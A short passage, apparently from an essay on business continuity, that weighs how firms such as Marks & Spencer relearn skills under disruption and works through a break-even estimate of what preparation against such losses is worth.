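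The best-supported reply is that firms relearn under pressure. The canned food manufacturer switched to spreadsheets within weeks, Marks & Spencer kept its shops supplied, and AccComp's accountants recovered their skills in about two years. But firms that improvised badly and then closed are less likely to have agreed to interviews, so the known cases probably look better than average. The planners at Marks & Spencer had also done similar work only a few years earlier.

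To account for this in the break-even rule, the loss without a fallback should be what the firm would lose after its employees had improvised as well as they could. Marks & Spencer's £300 million loss was roughly that. Preparation is then worth only the further losses it would prevent. If it had spared Marks & Spencer six of its 19 weeks of heavy food waste, it would have saved about £42 million. At a 5% yearly chance of such a disruption, that saving is worth £2.1 million a year, which would easily cover saved data, a simple rule and some cheap drills, but not the whole £3.9 million programme.
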